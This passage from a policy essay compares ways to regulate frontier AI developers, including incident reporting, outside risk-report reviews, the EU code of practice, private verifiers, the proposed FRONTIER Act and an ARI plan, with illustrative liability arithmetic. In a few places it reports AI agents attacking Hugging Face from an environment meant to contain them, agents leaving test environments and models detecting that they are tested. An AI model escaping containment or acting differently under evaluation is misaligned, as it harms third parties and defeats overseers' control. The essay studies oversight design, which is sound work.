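The results were mixed. In 2004 Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported were mostly minor, such as missing paperwork, compared with the ones the agency found itself. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that factories were more likely to report violations if the agency had recently taken enforcement action against them or if state law gave them immunity for what they reported. In 2011 they found that factories that reported violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. More responsible factories may have been more willing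 to report, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement.

Protection therefore seems to help most when a company thinks an inspector might find the problem anyway. Frontier developers have had less reason to think so, since hardly anyone outside could search their internal records. Fixing a serious flaw is also expensive, because it may mean delaying a model. An amnesty alone would probably lead developers to report mainly minor problems, much as it did with factories.

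### How the duties compare

Evidence is useful for regulating a model if it is relevant to the harm, is hard to fake, holds up when an outsider checks it, and arrives in time to affect the model's release. The table applies these four tests to the main kinds of duty.

| Duty | Does the evidence bear on the harm? | Is it hard to fake? | Can an outsider check it? | Can it change a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
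| Report incidents by a deadline | Yes, if the definition includes near misses | Fairly, but a developer can avoid looking | The date easily, a missing report rarely | Only later releases |
| Assess models above a compute threshold | Weakly | Fairly | Yes | Only by triggering other duties |
| Pass a fixed test | Depends on the test | No, if developers can train for it | Yes | Yes |
| Follow a published framework, with a procedural audit | Weakly | Fairly | Yes | Only if the framework requires it |
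| Write a risk report, with a substantive outside review | Yes | Only if the reviewer has wide access | Partly, because of redactions | Only if someone can act on it |

Risk reports do best on the first test. Anthropic's covered monitoring failures, faulty training and models used only inside the company, none of which a compute threshold or a test score would have revealed. But most of what outsiders learned about the quality of that evidence came from METR's review. Without it, the public would have had only Anthropic's own long report, which rated the company's risk as low.

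The problems METR found did not stop a release, though a failed test can. METR published its review on 20 October, about three months after the date the assessment covered. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't.

If a law requires a review only at public release, the review may come too late for the models that most need it. A developer may use a model for its own research before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release.

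## Can a law give developers certainty and still produce real evidence?

A law can start as an open standard and become more like a bright-line rule later. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin with broad duties, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level", and add specific rules as best practice emerges. A few requirements could be specific from the start, including what developers must report about their models. Requirements to prevent misuse would stay general for now, because the best techniques keep changing.

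Schuett and colleagues want regulators to judge developers before harm occurs, instead of leaving that judgment to a court afterwards. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new system, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices, much like the embedded evaluators Amodei later proposed. Independent evaluators would test the models and check whether developers had followed their own safety policies. Governments would urgently need to hire people who could tell a good safety case from a bad one.

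### Do the assumptions still hold?

This advice depends on seven assumptions, which the table compares with the events of 2025 and 2026.

| Assumption | Do later events support it? |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Yes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an environment meant to contain them |
| Many safety practices are still new | Mostly. Developers still struggle to rule out misalignment, but incident reports and published frameworks are now routine |
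| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Partly. They have the models and the data, but METR's request for transcripts led Anthropic to an incident it had missed |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public's | Yes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Yes. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents |
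| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Unclear |
| Developers can handle legal uncertainty | Financially, yes, but it may make them less careful |

Judging a safety case may be harder than Schuett and colleagues expected. METR's specialists weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and a new government office would probably do no better. But someone who can't tell whether a safety argument is sound could hardly write a test that determines whether a system is safe. So judging safety cases may still be easier than writing rules, even if both are very hard.

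Schuett and colleagues thought developers could handle uncertainty because they had millions of customers and were worth billions of dollars. Developers are much richer now, but unpredictable courts may still make them less careful, as in the earlier liability example. Early oversight could reduce that problem if the regulator told developers what was missing.

A company that would abuse a broad principle might also game a rule, so distrust of developers isn't enough reason to choose one over the other. Schuett and colleagues would consider starting with more rules if adequate safety measures already existed, outsiders could improve them as well as developers can, and legal certainty were a key aim. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and later became more principle-based. The regulator's own experts wrote those rules, but AI regulators have few people who could do the same.

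### The EU's code of practice

Until official technical standards exist for general-purpose models, developers can rely on the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Following the code carries less legal weight than following an official standard, which creates a presumption of compliance, and it doesn't protect a developer from private lawsuits. But a developer that signs the code knows what the regulator expects, and the Commission must take the developer's commitments into account when setting a fine.

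Besides writing a framework and model reports, the developer must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through a full assessment, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A developer could exploit these exceptions by exaggerating the similarity or offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, so the AI Office has to challenge weak limits as well as weak tests.

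### Private verifiers in return for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise several private bodies to check whether developers met a heightened standard of care. A developer that joined one of these bodies and satisfied it would gain protection from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Someone who lost money to a fraudster using the model, for example, could not sue the developer. The private bodies would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. They would oversee the whole company rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a law that regulates particular models soon goes out of date.

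Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a similar system. Fathom is a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when the paper appeared. Under its plan, a government would set safety goals, and independent verification organisations would write the technical criteria and certify companies against them. Fathom treats protection from lawsuits as one possible incentive, alongside the commercial value of a trusted seal. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from companies, including frontier developers.

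Fathom cites Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies products such as smoke alarms, as one precedent. A laboratory can expose an alarm to smoke hundreds of times and count the failures. A verifier cannot run repeated trials of a catastrophe, so certifying a frontier model would depend much more on judgement.

A legislature that adopted either plan with legal protection would be promising that protection before anyone knew what evidence the verifiers would demand. Developers could look for the most lenient verifier. They could also look for the most lenient state if states recognised one another's results, as Fathom suggests and as they already do with driving licences. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and limits the protection to misuse by customers. OpenAI probably could not have used that protection after the Hugging Face attack, because no customer had told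 the agents to carry out the attack.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make private verification compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and it was referred to two House committees the same day. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

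Rep. Jay Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" when announcing the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's deadlines are clear, but its central test is an open standard. A developer's safeguards must be good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier expected a model to bring $60 billion of benefits and thought a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model could pass with a 5% chance of catastrophe, because the expected loss would be $50 billion. A developer could also pass by exaggerating the benefits, without making the model any safer.

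Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. An earlier draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte would have covered other large frontier developers as well. The verifier would see unredacted records, disclose any limits on its access, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another week to judge the answer. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time.

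The bill would produce better evidence about near misses than SB 53 does. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so developers and officials could disagree about whether an agent that briefly left its test environment counts.

Developers would get no safe harbour or presumption in return, but they would gain a single set of federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws these rules are meant to displace. Developers would also know how the government could stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend one over an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, but would have to give reasons and state the conditions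 for lifting the order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. After the unexplained restrictions of June 2026, developers might value knowing this as much as protection from lawsuits.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This would let methods improve without a new statute. But the developer would choose its own verifier, and the duty to hire one would never start if no organisation qualified for a licence. The department could raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so increasingly capable models could fall outside the bill, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models apparently would.

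### Standards set by the government

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government a larger role. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework. Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. Private verifiers could later help check whether developers followed their frameworks, but only the government could decide whether a framework was adequate. Unlike Google's industry-funded regulator, the verifiers could not write rules.

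The developer would have to explain how it tests for each type of risk, why those tests are enough, and which results would make it act. It would also file quarterly figures on how much of its AI research it had automated and how much of that work people reviewed. It would have to report an important change within four business days.

In return, the developer would know the minimum standards in advance, and meeting them would satisfy state requirements that covered the same conduct and were no stricter. It would get no protection from lawsuits, but the regulator could not punish it solely for making a truthful disclosure.

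A developer might game ARI's system by hiding its best safeguards, because the regulator could raise the minimum after one company showed that a stronger measure worked. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Managers in planned economies, for instance, held back output because a good year would bring a higher target. A leading developer might still reveal a safeguard that its rivals would struggle to copy.

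### How much evidence can protection buy?

The earlier liability example gives a rough idea of what lawmakers could ask for in return for protection. The developer has a 20% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Its lowest expected cost under an open standard was $170 million with predictable courts and $180 million with unpredictable ones. Suppose a new law grants a rebuttable presumption to a developer that spends $100 million on safety, and this reduces the chance of liability after harm to 10%. Its expected cost would be

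*$100 million + 20% × 10% × $1 billion = $120 million.*

The table shows how much extra auditing and disclosure the developer would accept to get the presumption. It also includes a developer that can pay only $300 million before going bankrupt. All the figures are illustrative.

| Developer and courts | Lowest cost under the open standard | Cost with the presumption | Most it would pay for extra auditing and disclosure |
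|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, predictable courts | $170m | $120m | **$50m** |
| Can pay in full, unpredictable courts | $180m | $120m | **$60m** |
| Can pay $300m, predictable courts | $114m | $106m | $8m |
| Can pay $300m, unpredictable courts | $96m | $106m | Nothing |

A developer that couldn't pay for the harm it caused has little reason to provide evidence in exchange for protection from lawsuits, and no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Voluntary schemes like Ball's and Fathom's might therefore attract developers that fear ordinary lawsuits but produce too little evidence about the worst risks. Lawmakers would probably have to require that evidence.

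Victims could also lose from the bargain. With unpredictable courts, they could expect to recover $120 million of a $200 million expected loss. The presumption would cut that recovery to $20 million. To leave victims no worse off, the extra safety work and auditing would have to reduce the chance of harm from 20% to about 9%. With predictable courts, a reduction to about 19% would be enough, because a careful developer would usually win its cases even without the presumption.

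### Four safeguards

Lawmakers can make protection harder to abuse by keeping test questions secret until the developer takes the test. The law could fix the subjects, the dates and the right to appeal, and let an evaluator choose the questions. If the evaluator drew 50 tasks from a pool of 1,000 each time, a developer that had kept every task from three earlier assessments would have seen at most 15% of the pool. The developer would be less sure of passing, but would still know when the result would arrive and what would follow from it. Secrecy wouldn't prevent a model from detecting that it was being tested.

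Someone other than the developer should choose the auditor, as in Gujarat's reformed pollution audits. ARI proposes paying verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, limiting how much of a verifier's revenue can come from one developer, and rotating verifiers. Once the verification market matured, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review. Two lenient verifiers might still agree, so ARI would also give government examiners a permanent role in carrying out some examinations.

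Protection should expire as the evidence behind it ages. A certificate might last for six months, and end sooner if the developer gave the model important new abilities or access. To preserve certainty, an expired certificate could still cover harm that occurred while it was valid. ARI's whole system would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would make Congress reconsider the law, but it would not keep the assessment of a particular model up to date.

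A developer that conceals a danger should lose its protection. In the example, suppose concealment would be discovered a quarter of the time, and discovery would raise the chance of liability after harm from 10% to 90%. Concealment would then raise the developer's expected liability from $20 million to $60 million. The developer might still hide a problem that cost $50 million to disclose and fix, unless the repair made an accident much less likely. If concealment were discovered half the time, expected liability would be $100 million, and disclosure would be cheaper. Protecting whistleblowers and giving investigators access to internal records could therefore matter as much as the penalty. The law would also have to require developers to search for dangers, because otherwise they could keep their protection by not looking.

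### Lenient verifiers and overstretched regulators

Verifiers that depend on developers for work may compete to be lenient. The usual proposed remedy is to take away a lenient verifier's licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But severe accidents are so rare that a lenient verifier could keep a clean record for years. The regulator would do better to repeat some assessments at random than to wait for something to go wrong.

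The FRONTIER Act would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. A small auditing firm could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar claim, so some protection may be necessary to attract any verifiers. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners do the same work, but would withdraw it once the public depended on the verifiers' findings. That seems a better compromise than permanently protecting careless verifiers.

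Protection may also make developers less careful. With predictable courts, the presumption in the example lowers safety spending from $140 million to $100 million. Lawmakers could require $140 million instead. The developer's expected cost would then be $160 million, so it would still accept the deal but pay at most $10 million more for auditing and disclosure. The more safety spending lawmakers require in exchange for protection, the less evidence they can ask for. ARI and Anthropic avoid this trade-off by making the duties compulsory and offering no protection from lawsuits, but developers are then left uncertain about what a court will decide.

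All of these designs need officials who can recognise a bad assessment. Having few developers helps, because examining five developers twice a year on each of ARI's five types of risk would take only 50 examinations a year. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory to find the staff. It expects the government to bring in private verifiers mainly because the number of examinations will grow, not because officials can't do the work. The FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only the cost of registering developers, so Congress would have to fund the rest.

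Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when the regulator is late. If the developer can release its model anyway, as OpenAI proposes, it has little reason to care whether the regulator has enough staff. If the developer has to wait, a shortage of examiners could cost it billions of dollars, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for a larger budget for the regulator.
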